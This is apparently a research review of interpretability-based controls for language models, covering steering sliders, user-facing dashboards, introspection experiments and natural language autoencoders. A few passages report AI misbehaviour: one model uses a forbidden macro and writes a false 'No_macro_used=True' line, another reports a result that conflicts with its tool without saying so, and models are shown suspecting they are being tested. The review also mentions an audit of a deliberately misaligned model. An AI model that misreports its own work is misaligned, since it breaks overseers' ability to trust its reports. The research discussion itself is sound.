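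They then discarded most of the candidates in two stages. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on the best move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. To check that a concept was new, they measured whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

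The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In one puzzle, most players would use a rook to attack the weakened black king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board.

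| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain is therefore less certain than reported, though luck alone is still an unlikely explanation.

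It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may start looking for quiet, strange moves, which would raise the score on any set of AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level already look for such moves. The study had no control for the grandmasters. For the AI student, it compared a copy trained on a concept's own positions with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved much less.

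The study could have included a control without recruiting more grandmasters. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so each could also have solved puzzles, before and after the training, for a concept that only a colleague had studied. If scores had risen just as much on those puzzles, the gain would have come from a general change in approach.

Studies of ordinary people show how much a control group can change the apparent benefit of an explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues that taught people to predict the results of a formula for blood alcohol. People who learned from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, got 63.6 percent right, only 4.6 percentage points more than the control group. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compares chains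 of people who learn a task from earlier participants. Some chains include an AI and others are entirely human, so the benefit of practice should appear in both.

### Adapting the tests to a feature panel

Most of these experiments used image networks, but the tasks carry over to text. A designer could show someone the browser page of examples for a "formal tone" feature, then two new sentences, and ask which one activates the feature more. A comparison group would see only the label, which would show whether the examples help. For a causal version, the designer would ask which of two words to delete to lower the feature's activation. The sentences should come from real letters and activate the feature at ordinary levels. Participants should rate their confidence after each answer to show whether confidence rises without accuracy.

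To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 67 percent, a study needs about 740 answers from each group. If each person answers 18 questions, that is about 41 people per group, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

Testing every feature this way would be expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their method would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost nearly $60,000, so it makes sense to test only the features that will appear in the product.

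Language models might replace some of the participants, but for now they are better suited to finding confusing questions in a pilot than to deciding whether a panel helps people. When *Beyond Proxy Metrics* gave 14 models an adapted version of the blood-alcohol experiment, eight put the three kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. But guessing would produce that order one time in six, and the differences between the human groups were small.

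## Testing whether internal controls help people get what they want

People who can't predict what a feature responds to may still get a better letter from a language model by moving the feature's slider. To test this, researchers have to give people a goal, let them work with and without the control, and compare the results. Three studies have done this with controls that change a language model's activations, with 49 participants in total. None of them compared the control with a similar-looking one that left the activations alone, so it is hard to tell how much of any benefit came from changing the activations.

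### Correcting a chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot's answers can depend on how old or educated the user seems, usually without the user noticing. Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner to make this visible (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). It uses the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, to estimate the user's age, gender, education and social class, and shows these estimates beside the chat window.

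The readings come from probes. To get conversations with users whose traits were known, the researchers had two language models invent 13,900 of them from instructions such as "This human user is a male." The software added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activation at its last token. The probes learned to sort these activations into categories such as "adult" and "older adult". The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on invented conversations they had not seen.

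To change the model's representation of the user, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message and used their weights to steer ten layers. They then asked the model 30 questions for each attribute under opposite settings, such as male and female, and GPT-4 guessed which reply belonged to which setting. It was right for 93 to 100 percent of the questions with the second set of probes, compared with 80 to 93 percent with the first. The dashboard therefore uses the first set to display the model's representation of the user and the second set to change it.

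The steering sometimes changed the model's factual claims as well as its emphasis. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested direct and connecting flights. With social class set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The 19 participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, a read-only dashboard for another, and the full dashboard for the third. On the full dashboard they could pin an attribute at 0 or 100 percent, and the chatbot would rewrite its answer.

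After six turns of conversation, the displayed age, gender and education matched what participants had reported 78 percent of the time (the researchers did not ask about class). This accuracy surprised eight of the 19 participants. But all 19 had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82 percent of the time. Averaged over whole conversations, accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women, and one woman said she was a little offended at not being understood.

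A reading can also correctly show how the model represents a user when that representation is wrong. One man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed "female". Chen and colleagues saw several such matches between the reading and the model's replies, though they don't report how often this happened. For a control panel, accuracy about the model is more useful than accuracy about the user, because it explains the strange reply and shows the user what to change.

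Nearly half the participants found biased answers, often by changing a setting and comparing the answers. When one participant set class to low, the model shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days, a bias the researchers had not expected. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. If the model draws its words at random, answers may differ by chance, so a careful user would regenerate several at each setting before concluding that the model is biased.

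On average, participants rated their desire to see the model's picture of them 6.11 out of 7, and their desire for the control buttons 6.00. Five still found the picture uncomfortable to see, and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its picture of them was correct, and people who discovered stereotypes trusted it less. People should trust a biased chatbot less, but a product team that measured only satisfaction might count that loss of trust as a failure.

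Five participants said they preferred the buttons to describing themselves in a prompt, but a button that inserted "I am a man" into the prompt would save the same typing. The probes' readings of the user are harder to replace because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable. A second model could guess the user's age and gender from the transcript, but nobody has checked whether its guesses would explain the replies as well as the probes do.

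### Three ways to set a preference

TalkTuner let people correct what a model had inferred about them. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of setting a preference. The chatbot ran on Gemma 2 9B and gave advice on gifts, holidays, restaurants and recipes. A steering strength from −100 to 100 moved its suggestions along one scale, such as budget to luxury.

The study tested four interfaces. With the slider, users set the strength themselves and could change it at any time. With calibration, they first compared pairs of replies generated at different strengths, and the program moved the setting they liked less towards the other. For example, if the two replies used −100 and 100 and the user slightly preferred the second, the first setting moved to the average, 0. If the user then slightly preferred the first, the second setting moved to 50. After two or three rounds,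 the program used the midpoint of the two settings, here 25. With learned steering, the program adjusted the strength after each message, so a message such as "too expensive" moved it towards budget options. Users could also type requests in all three of these interfaces. The fourth offered only typing.

Before they started, the 14 participants rated their own preferences from 1 to 10 on each scale. Bo and colleagues then scored the chatbot's replies by comparing them with Yelp reviews:

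score = similarity to reviews of expensive places − similarity to reviews of cheap places

A reply with similarities of 0.50 and 0.38 would score 0.12, which leans towards luxury. The table gives correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Interface | Stated preference and reply | Steering strength and reply | People who rated it likeliest to use again |
|---|---|---|---|
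| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 | 6 |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 0.04 | 3 |
| Learned steering | 0.26 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Typing only | 0.11 | – | 0 |

The slider and calibration matched people's preferences better than typing alone. Calibration matched best, even though its steering strength had no relation to the replies. One participant wanted luxury, but their calibration ended at −75, far towards budget, and they corrected it by typing requests for "reputable or designer options". Some of the match therefore came from typing, so calibration's result, the highest figure in the study, is poor evidence for steering.

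The correlations are also less certain than the paper suggests. Bo and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the slider and calibration, but they evidently treated every reply as an independent data point, even though each person stated only one preference per task. With 14 independent points, a correlation of 0.46 would have a p-value of about 0.1. The score also favours the slider, because it measures only the quality that the slider controls. Someone who typed "she loves gardening" might get a much better gift idea without changing the score.

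Participants' ratings of satisfaction, perceived control and likelihood of using the chatbot again did not differ significantly between the steered interfaces and typing. They expected the steered versions to remember their preferences better, but the study had no second session to test this. None of the 14 participants liked the typing-only version best. With three steered versions and one unsteered, random ratings would produce that result only about 2 percent of the time, so the steered versions probably had some appeal, though it may have been novelty.

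In interviews, people differed in how much control they wanted, which may explain why the averages were so similar. Some wanted to set the slider themselves, while another wanted the program to "let me just dump my thoughts" and work out the preferences itself. One person found the learned version's display of its guess "judgy". Bo and colleagues describe typing alone as a relatively weak baseline, since it gave users no help with writing a prompt, and they recommend a larger study.

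### Sliders for changes that writers had not named

TalkTuner and the steerable chatbots offered attributes that researchers had chosen. DimSteer, the writing tool described at the start, instead derives its attributes from 30 replies to each prompt, sampled from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A second language model reads the replies from both ends of each slider's direction and names the slider. The sliders were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance" for a description of a thunderstorm, and "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness" for an urgent message about a software crash.

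Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 people revise the same five drafts with prompts and with sliders. Half of them used the sliders first. Each participant chose the subject of one draft. The tool lets people combine prompts and sliders, but participants had to rely on the sliders in the slider half of the study.

| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
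| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| People who felt more in control | 7 | 9 |
| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

People finished sooner with the sliders even though they made more changes, a median of 4.5 per task compared with 3.5 prompts. At about 15 seconds per change, they spent over a minute of each task waiting for the model. But people with only a few sliders may also finish sooner because they run out of things to try. Participants judged their own success, and nobody else compared the finished texts, so the study doesn't show how the sliders affected the quality of the writing.

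Fifteen of the 16 participants doubted that they would have asked for the same changes in a prompt, but at least two had already described the change they wanted in other words before they saw the sliders. One wanted a work message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as what they had meant. Another wanted a message to be "more straight to the point" and chose "Directness". "Dissonance" is a better example of a change someone might not have put in a prompt, because that participant wanted the storm to feel uncomfortable and couldn't think how to describe it. The sliders evidently helped people name what they wanted, but it is less clear how often they suggested something new.

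Participants thought the labels described the changes fairly well. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described (median rating 4.5, where 4 was neutral). Thirteen used the view that marks differences between drafts, and five made their own slider.

With 16 people, the 9 to 7 and 8 to 8 splits don't show that people like the two interfaces equally, because an even split is compatible with a true share preferring either one of anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. People who preferred prompts valued being able to say exactly what they wanted, and several participants asked for both.

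Mallavarapu and Gu also ran a first test of whether the activations were needed to choose the sliders. Eight other people saw two sets of labels for each of four prompts, one from DimSteer and one suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, which could happen by chance even if they had no overall preference. They found similar shares of the individual labels from each source useful (81 and 84 percent), but they found 29 percent of DimSteer's labels both useful and unexpected, compared with 17 percent of the chat model's. Nobody moved a slider in this test, so it shows at most that sampling a model's activations may produce less obvious options.

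### Similar gains without steering activations

Two other systems give users buttons and sliders without changing any activations. Both did well compared with a chat window, which makes it harder to attribute the gains in the three steering studies to steering itself.

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) turns direct manipulation into prompts. When a user selects a word and types "synonym", the program asks the model to rewrite only that word and replaces it with the answer. The instruction then becomes a button that the user can apply to other words, and an undo button reverses each change. The rest of the passage can't change, which an activation slider can't guarantee because it regenerates the whole draft.

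Twelve people edited text, code and drawings with DirectGPT and with a copy of ChatGPT that used the same model. They took 56 seconds per task with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the ChatGPT copy. They rated their DirectGPT results closer to the target (4.84 against 3.89 out of 5) and the output 2.67 points easier to control on a five-point scale. Three of every four tasks were edits to particular parts of the text, code or picture, which suit selection with a mouse. For the fourth, such as putting a whole story into the future tense, people prompted without selecting anything. DirectGPT cut the time per task by about 52 percent and DimSteer by about 44 percent, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

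Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, made sliders from phrases in the user's own prompt. In their system, Malleable Prompting, "funny" can become a slider, "3 paragraphs" a counter and "add a table" a switch. The funny slider works on next-word probabilities. At each step, the program runs the model with and without the phrase and amplifies the difference:

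log p(new) = log p(without phrase) + λ × [log p(with phrase) − log p(without phrase)]

Here λ is the slider's position, from 0 to 3. Suppose that "ridiculous" has a probability of 0.02 without "funny" and 0.08 with it, while "delicious" falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The phrase makes "ridiculous" four times as likely and "delicious" half as likely. At λ = 2, the program applies each change twice, giving 0.32 and 0.025 before rescaling. "Ridiculous" is then about 13 times as likely as "delicious", compared with 1.6 times at λ = 1. The method resembles DExperts but uses one model as both the expert and the anti-expert, so it doesn't require training or finding a direction.

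Zhang and colleagues compared their slider with putting a number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". A language model rated the intensity of each quality in the results. A perfect slider would raise the rating by 1 point for every step on a seven-point scale. Their slider raised it by 0.61, and the number in the prompt raised it by 0.32. A slider that only rewrites the prompt may therefore be rather weak, at least with an eight-billion-parameter model like the one they used.

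In the user study, 12 people tried to reproduce three versions of an email or an explanation, using Malleable Prompting for one task and an ordinary chat window for the other. A rater who didn't know which interface had produced each text checked it for four target qualities, and a second rater reviewed the scores. Texts made with the widgets averaged 3.61 of the four qualities, compared with 3.31 for chat. The participants' own ratings differed far more. They rated their sense of control 6.25 out of 7 with the widgets and 4.08 with chat. Participants' ratings alone, which are most of what the DimSteer study collected, could therefore make an interface seem much more helpful than it is.

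All 12 participants also valued a button that added suggested preferences to a short prompt. GPT-5.3 wrote these suggestions without access to the activations of the model that produced the text. An ordinary language model can therefore let people recognise an option instead of thinking of it themselves, which is the benefit DimSteer emphasises. But Malleable Prompting also came with highlighting and a map of earlier drafts, so the study doesn't show which part helped.

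People had to learn how strongly each slider could affect the text. One participant first pushed a slider for a quality such as "professional" to its maximum, because the middle positions were hard to interpret without seeing the extreme. DimSteer shows sample text from both ends of each slider, which should make the range easier to learn. Eight of the 12 participants preferred prompting alone for simple, well-defined tasks.

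### Controls for people who don't work with models

Most of the people in these studies were practised users. TalkTuner's participants were mostly students and researchers, all of DimSteer's had experience with prompts, and DirectGPT's study required experience with both programming and ChatGPT. The results could therefore understate or overstate how much sliders help beginners. Beginners may gain more from sliders because practised users already write better prompts, but practised users may be quicker to notice when a slider has gone wrong.

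*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes a 2025 project to make feature steering usable by laypeople. The interface was built on Goodfire's software for steering Llama 3.1 8B. After finding that existing tools overwhelmed people with the number of features they could adjust, the designers simplified the controls and showed responses side by side so that people could learn what steering did. In user testing, the most valuable use was creating a persona, a version of the model with a character suited to a particular job. This makes sense because someone can set up a persona once, compare a few replies and then leave the sliders alone. The tests guided the design, but they don't establish that the finished interface works better than a written description of the same persona.

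*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an interface for people who design their own chatbots by writing instructions. Before the chatbot is deployed, the interface shows scores for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, calculated from the activations that the instructions produce. In an online study comparing the interface with one that had no such display, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. A judgment counted as wrong if it disagreed with the activation scores, which could be wrong too. Still, the result suggests that people find it hard to foresee what their instructions will do, which is a reason to give them some kind of forecast. To show that the display helps, researchers would need to check whether people who see it build chatbots that behave more as they intended.

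### A study that would separate the slider from the steering

A better study would compare three versions of one writing tool. The first would have only a text box. The second would add sliders that insert a written instruction into the prompt, such as "formality: 5 out of 7". The third would have identical sliders that steer the model's activations instead. All three would use the same model, regenerate the whole letter after each adjustment and have the same waiting time. They would also mark the changes between drafts and let users undo them. Each person would use all three in random order, without knowing how the sliders worked.

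The study should also vary where the labels come from. Half the participants would see labels that a language model suggested from the prompt, and the other half would see labels found with DimSteer's method of sampling replies. Both kinds of label can work with both kinds of slider, because DimSteer can already compute a contrast vector from a typed label, and a program can put a discovered label into a written instruction.

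Each person would revise letters to match targets, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and one letter of their own. Zhang and colleagues prepared their targets with help from the chat baseline, so it would be fairer to have professional writers produce them without any of the tools. Every letter would include several facts that must survive, such as a deadline and a price. The researchers would measure:

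- how close each letter is to its target, according to people who don't know which version produced it
- how many of the facts are still correct
- working time, with waiting time recorded separately
- whether participants can predict, before moving a slider, which of two drafts it will produce
- ratings of effort and control
- which of their own finished letters participants would send, when they see them a week later without labels

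The first measure would answer the main question. The fourth tests understanding as well as control. The last comes after a delay, so people have time to forget which version felt easiest.

One extra task would use a slider that does nothing except generate a new draft. If people feel as much in control with it as with a working slider, their ratings mostly reflect the pleasure of having a slider. The researchers should warn participants that some controls may not work and tell them afterwards which one was fake.

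The samples so far are much too small for these comparisons. If 60 percent of people would choose the letter made with activation steering over the one made with written instructions, a study would need about 195 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. With 16 people, the chance is about 7 percent. Comparing the two sources of labels would take still more people, because each participant sees only one kind.

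Studies of that size are practical. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes experiments with 297, 1,506 and 2,028 people, using a chatbot steered to varying degrees to seek a relationship with the user. In the smallest, people ranked four replies to the same prompt, each generated at a different steering strength. The researchers set the strengths, so the experiments don't show how people use a slider. But a pilot could use the same ranking task to check that each slider works evenly before anyone writes a letter with it.

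The study should include at least one larger open model, since written instructions might work better there. A designer could then read the main outcomes as follows:

| Result | What a designer should do |
|---|---|
| Both sliders beat the text box by about the same amount | Build sliders on written instructions, which work with almost any model |
| The steering slider beats the written-instruction slider | Use an open model and steer its activations |
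| Labels from sampled replies work better with both kinds of slider | Read the activations to find options, but make the changes through prompts |
| People rate sliders higher but match the targets no better | Offer sliders for comfort, without claiming that they give more control |

A dashboard like TalkTuner's needs a different comparison. One group would see probe readings, another would see a second model's guesses based on the transcript, and a third would see only the chat. The researchers would plant biases in the chatbot and count how many each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

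## Choosing between written instructions and internal controls for capable models

A designer who can't wait for such a study has to choose on weaker evidence. Most experiments so far used small open models, while the strongest commercial models are the easiest to direct in words. The choice therefore depends partly on what written instructions do better as models improve, and partly on whether internal controls do anything that instructions can't.

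### What a specification holds

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model to clean up a year of invoices. In the instructions, the bookkeeper might name the folders to use, forbid emailing suppliers, make an exception for Norwegian customers, and tell the model to stop and ask if two totals differ by more than $50. Fifty sliders with seven positions each allow about 10⁴² settings, but none of them means "don't email the suppliers", because a slider sets the amount of one quality and can't refer to a particular file or state a condition.

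Even Goodfire, a company that sold internal controls, presented steering as an addition to a carefully written prompt in its November 2024 post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The post recommended further training for anyone who wanted to give a model new knowledge.

Written instructions also have limits. People can't always find the right words, as with the storm writer who chose "Dissonance", and capable models sometimes ignore instructions they have evidently processed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases from Anthropic's audits of its own models. Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros in a task, used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Claude Opus 4.6, told to report results accurately, got 492 from a rigged calculator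 and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The auditors were looking for bad behaviour, so these cases don't show how often it happens. Clearer wording would probably not have prevented the first case, since the false line repeats the instruction.

None of the steering studies described so far involved a task lasting hours. The argument for written specifications in long tasks is that they can express requirements that sliders can't, but nobody has measured how the two compare on such tasks.

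### A slider position worth twenty examples

Steering and prompts can both vary by degree, since a prompt can ask for 100 words or for "formality: 2/7". Goodfire's main argument for steering was that it varies by degree while prompts often force a yes-or-no choice, which overstates the difference. But in the test by Zhang and colleagues, each step in a prompt's number changed the text only about half as much as a step on their slider.

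Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and prompting shift the same thing, the odds that the model assigns to a concept such as a persona. Their formula adds the two effects:

log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt, and b is the starting log odds. The numbers a, γ and α are fitted to the model's answers, and this α is not a steering strength. Steering shifts the model's starting log odds by a fixed amount, whatever the text contains, while each example adds less evidence than the one before.

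Suppose a = 1, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the last term is √N. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 36 examples, because √36 = 6. At a steering strength of 2 it needs only 16, so the steering replaces 20 examples. With 16 examples in the prompt, strengths of 0, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 12, 50 and 88 percent.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with up to 128 examples, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. In most of the tasks, they checked whether the model would say things that fit a persona, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want" for a psychopath. Their predictions for steering strengths they had left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

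The formula suggests two problems for slider design. Most of the visible change happens over a short stretch of the slider, and that stretch moves as the prompt changes, so a user can't learn one good position and keep it. The push from steering also stays constant, so a long conversation can add enough evidence for the opposite style to outweigh it. The second problem goes beyond what the researchers tested, since their examples all supported the concept, but it fits the Phi-3 Mini experiment, in which steering resisted gradual attacks no better than a system prompt.

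The account is also narrower than real writing, covering only yes-or-no concepts, one way of making steering vectors, and average behaviour. Steering had no clear effect on some models, and the formula stopped working at high strengths. The account also treats each concept separately, whereas *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering for sadness also changed a model's readings for anger. Still, if a model already represents a concept, a slider and a set of examples may produce much the same result, and the designer can choose whichever is easier to use.

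### Steering without asking

Adjusting a model's features directly should still work when the model misreads or ignores a written instruction. Bissell (2025), a Goodfire engineer, demonstrated this with a Llama model in his talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*. He gave the model his email address and told it to keep it confidential. The model agreed, then revealed the address as soon as he asked. Bissell selected the word "confidential" in the model's reply, looked at the features active there, and raised one for sensitive information by about 60 percent. The model then refused to give the address. This was a single demonstration, and he didn't compare the adjustment with a firmer prompt or a stronger model.

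The model may also react to the steering itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could report a change to their activations. In one run, he told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added a contrast vector for text in capitals, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported one related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

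Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength, with almost no false alarms. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which used 821 concepts and two large open models, argues that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a test with only steered and unsteered runs can't show whether a model detects a change to its activations or just notices something unusual. They added runs in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, so the result weakens Lindsey's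 interpretation without refuting it.

How often models report steering also depends on how researchers ask. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3 percent of injections by default and 39.9 percent after reading an argument that AI introspection is possible. Other researchers raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent with light further training (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). In these tests, researchers invited the model to look for tampering, so the results provide little evidence on whether a gentle warmth slider would make a model behave oddly.

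In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply, where it made no sense, and Claude then called it an accident. When he also added a "bread" vector to the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. If a slider makes a model write a cheerful letter, someone who asks about the tone may likewise be told that the model chose it. The interface should therefore display the slider settings, because the model's explanation may be wrong.

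### From a request to a set of features, and back

Goodfire ran a service called Ember for steering open models. A developer began with a variant, which was a Llama model plus a list of changes to its features. A tool called Auto Steer turned a typed request into feature settings and added them to the list, which the developer could save as a file and load for another conversation. Goodfire's *Quickstart* also describes searching for features by meaning and finding them by comparing two sets of examples.

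The user makes the request once, and the resulting feature settings affect every token. Unlike a prompt, the request produces a list of settings that someone can read and adjust. But the request can only use features in the dictionary, and the system may choose them poorly, just as a model may misinterpret a prompt. With Auto Steer, the two Llama models also gave many fewer correct answers, as the earlier comparison with prompting showed.

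Goodfire claimed that steering would make it easier to serve, say, ten groups of customers who each want a different style. This advantage is weak because a developer can store ten short instructions as easily as ten lists of features.

Ember could also make changes conditional. A developer could raise the joke features whenever the pirate features were active, or stop the reply if the pirate features exceeded 0.75. Bissell demonstrated a program that inserted a written instruction to recommend Coca-Cola when a feature for beverages became active in the middle of a reply about drinks to serve with pizza. The model followed the instruction, but he didn't show what it would have recommended without it.

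Bissell's arrangement seems more promising than Auto Steer, at least for open models. Features often detect a topic better than they steer towards it, so the program can use the activations to determine when to act, then give the model a written instruction. The model also gets the instruction when it needs it, rather than several thousand words earlier.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

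A feature panel can describe an activation only with labels from its dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from copies of the model they wanted to study. The method has three steps:

1. The original model, which stays unchanged, processes some text and produces an activation h at one token.
2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs.
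3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce h again.

Training rewards the verbalizer for paragraphs that lead to a close reconstruction. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, because some early runs without this step produced garbled explanations. They measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

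FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are average squared distances. If they are 0.3 and 1, the FVE is 0.7. The summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A person can also steer by editing the explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit as the likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout and also replaced related words such as "habit" and "carrots". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered along the difference between the results, with a strength set relative to the length of h.

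The model then ended the couplet with "a ferocious mouse". This kind of control is attractive because the user edits a sentence instead of looking for a feature. But it worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". An earlier Claude model was also already known to plan its rhyme in advance for this couplet, so the success rate for ordinary letters could be lower.

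A second experiment changed a decision instead of a word. The system prompt hinted that the model would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, odd answers became more common than with a random vector. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

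### Can anyone rely on the explanation?

Training checks only whether an explanation carries enough information to recover the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a false description can pass this check, just as "the man drinking champagne" may lead you to the right party guest even if his glass contains apple juice.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of one released NLA to judge which of two accounts better fitted an activation. The activation's own account beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions with a single claim changed only 60.2 percent of the time, about 1.5 standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The study treated the verbalizer's text as the true account, so any mistakes in it would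 blur the result. Even so, someone reading an explanation usually needs to know whether a particular claim is true, and this method barely distinguished true claims from false ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were right more often about broad themes than about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, but Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

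These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about things the model hasn't written, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, are more valuable, but there is no known answer to check them against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should raise or lower the suspicion, by making test prompts more realistic and by steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test. Signs of suspicion in the explanations generally rose and fell as expected.

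According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), signs that the model suspected a test appeared on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in fewer than 1 percent of real conversations. That contrast is good evidence that the explanations contain something the replies leave out. The 26 percent depends on how many tokens the researchers sample and how they grade the explanations, so it doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

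The best example of acting on an explanation involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not, which gave them evidence to act on.

An auditing test also supports using the explanations as leads. AI agents had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. They succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, so the explanations helped but usually weren't enough.

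The method takes too much compute to explain a whole draft live. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 300-token letter would take 150,000. A writing tool could instead explain one word when the user clicks on it.

### The words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) introduces the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words instead of a paragraph. It improves on the logit lens by accounting for the layers between the activation and the output.

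To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation there would change the final-layer activations at the same token and all later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix, J, for that layer. To read an activation h, they compute:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the final scoring matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring words are those the activation makes the model more likely to use, either immediately or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

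The lens also gives each word a direction, so researchers can swap two concepts. If an activation's readings are 5 for "France" and 1 for "Japan", they set them to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Anthropic reports that Claude can use the same representation of France to recall its capital, currency or continent. A successful swap should therefore change the answers to several questions, and checking those answers is a stricter test than checking whether the word "Japan" appears.

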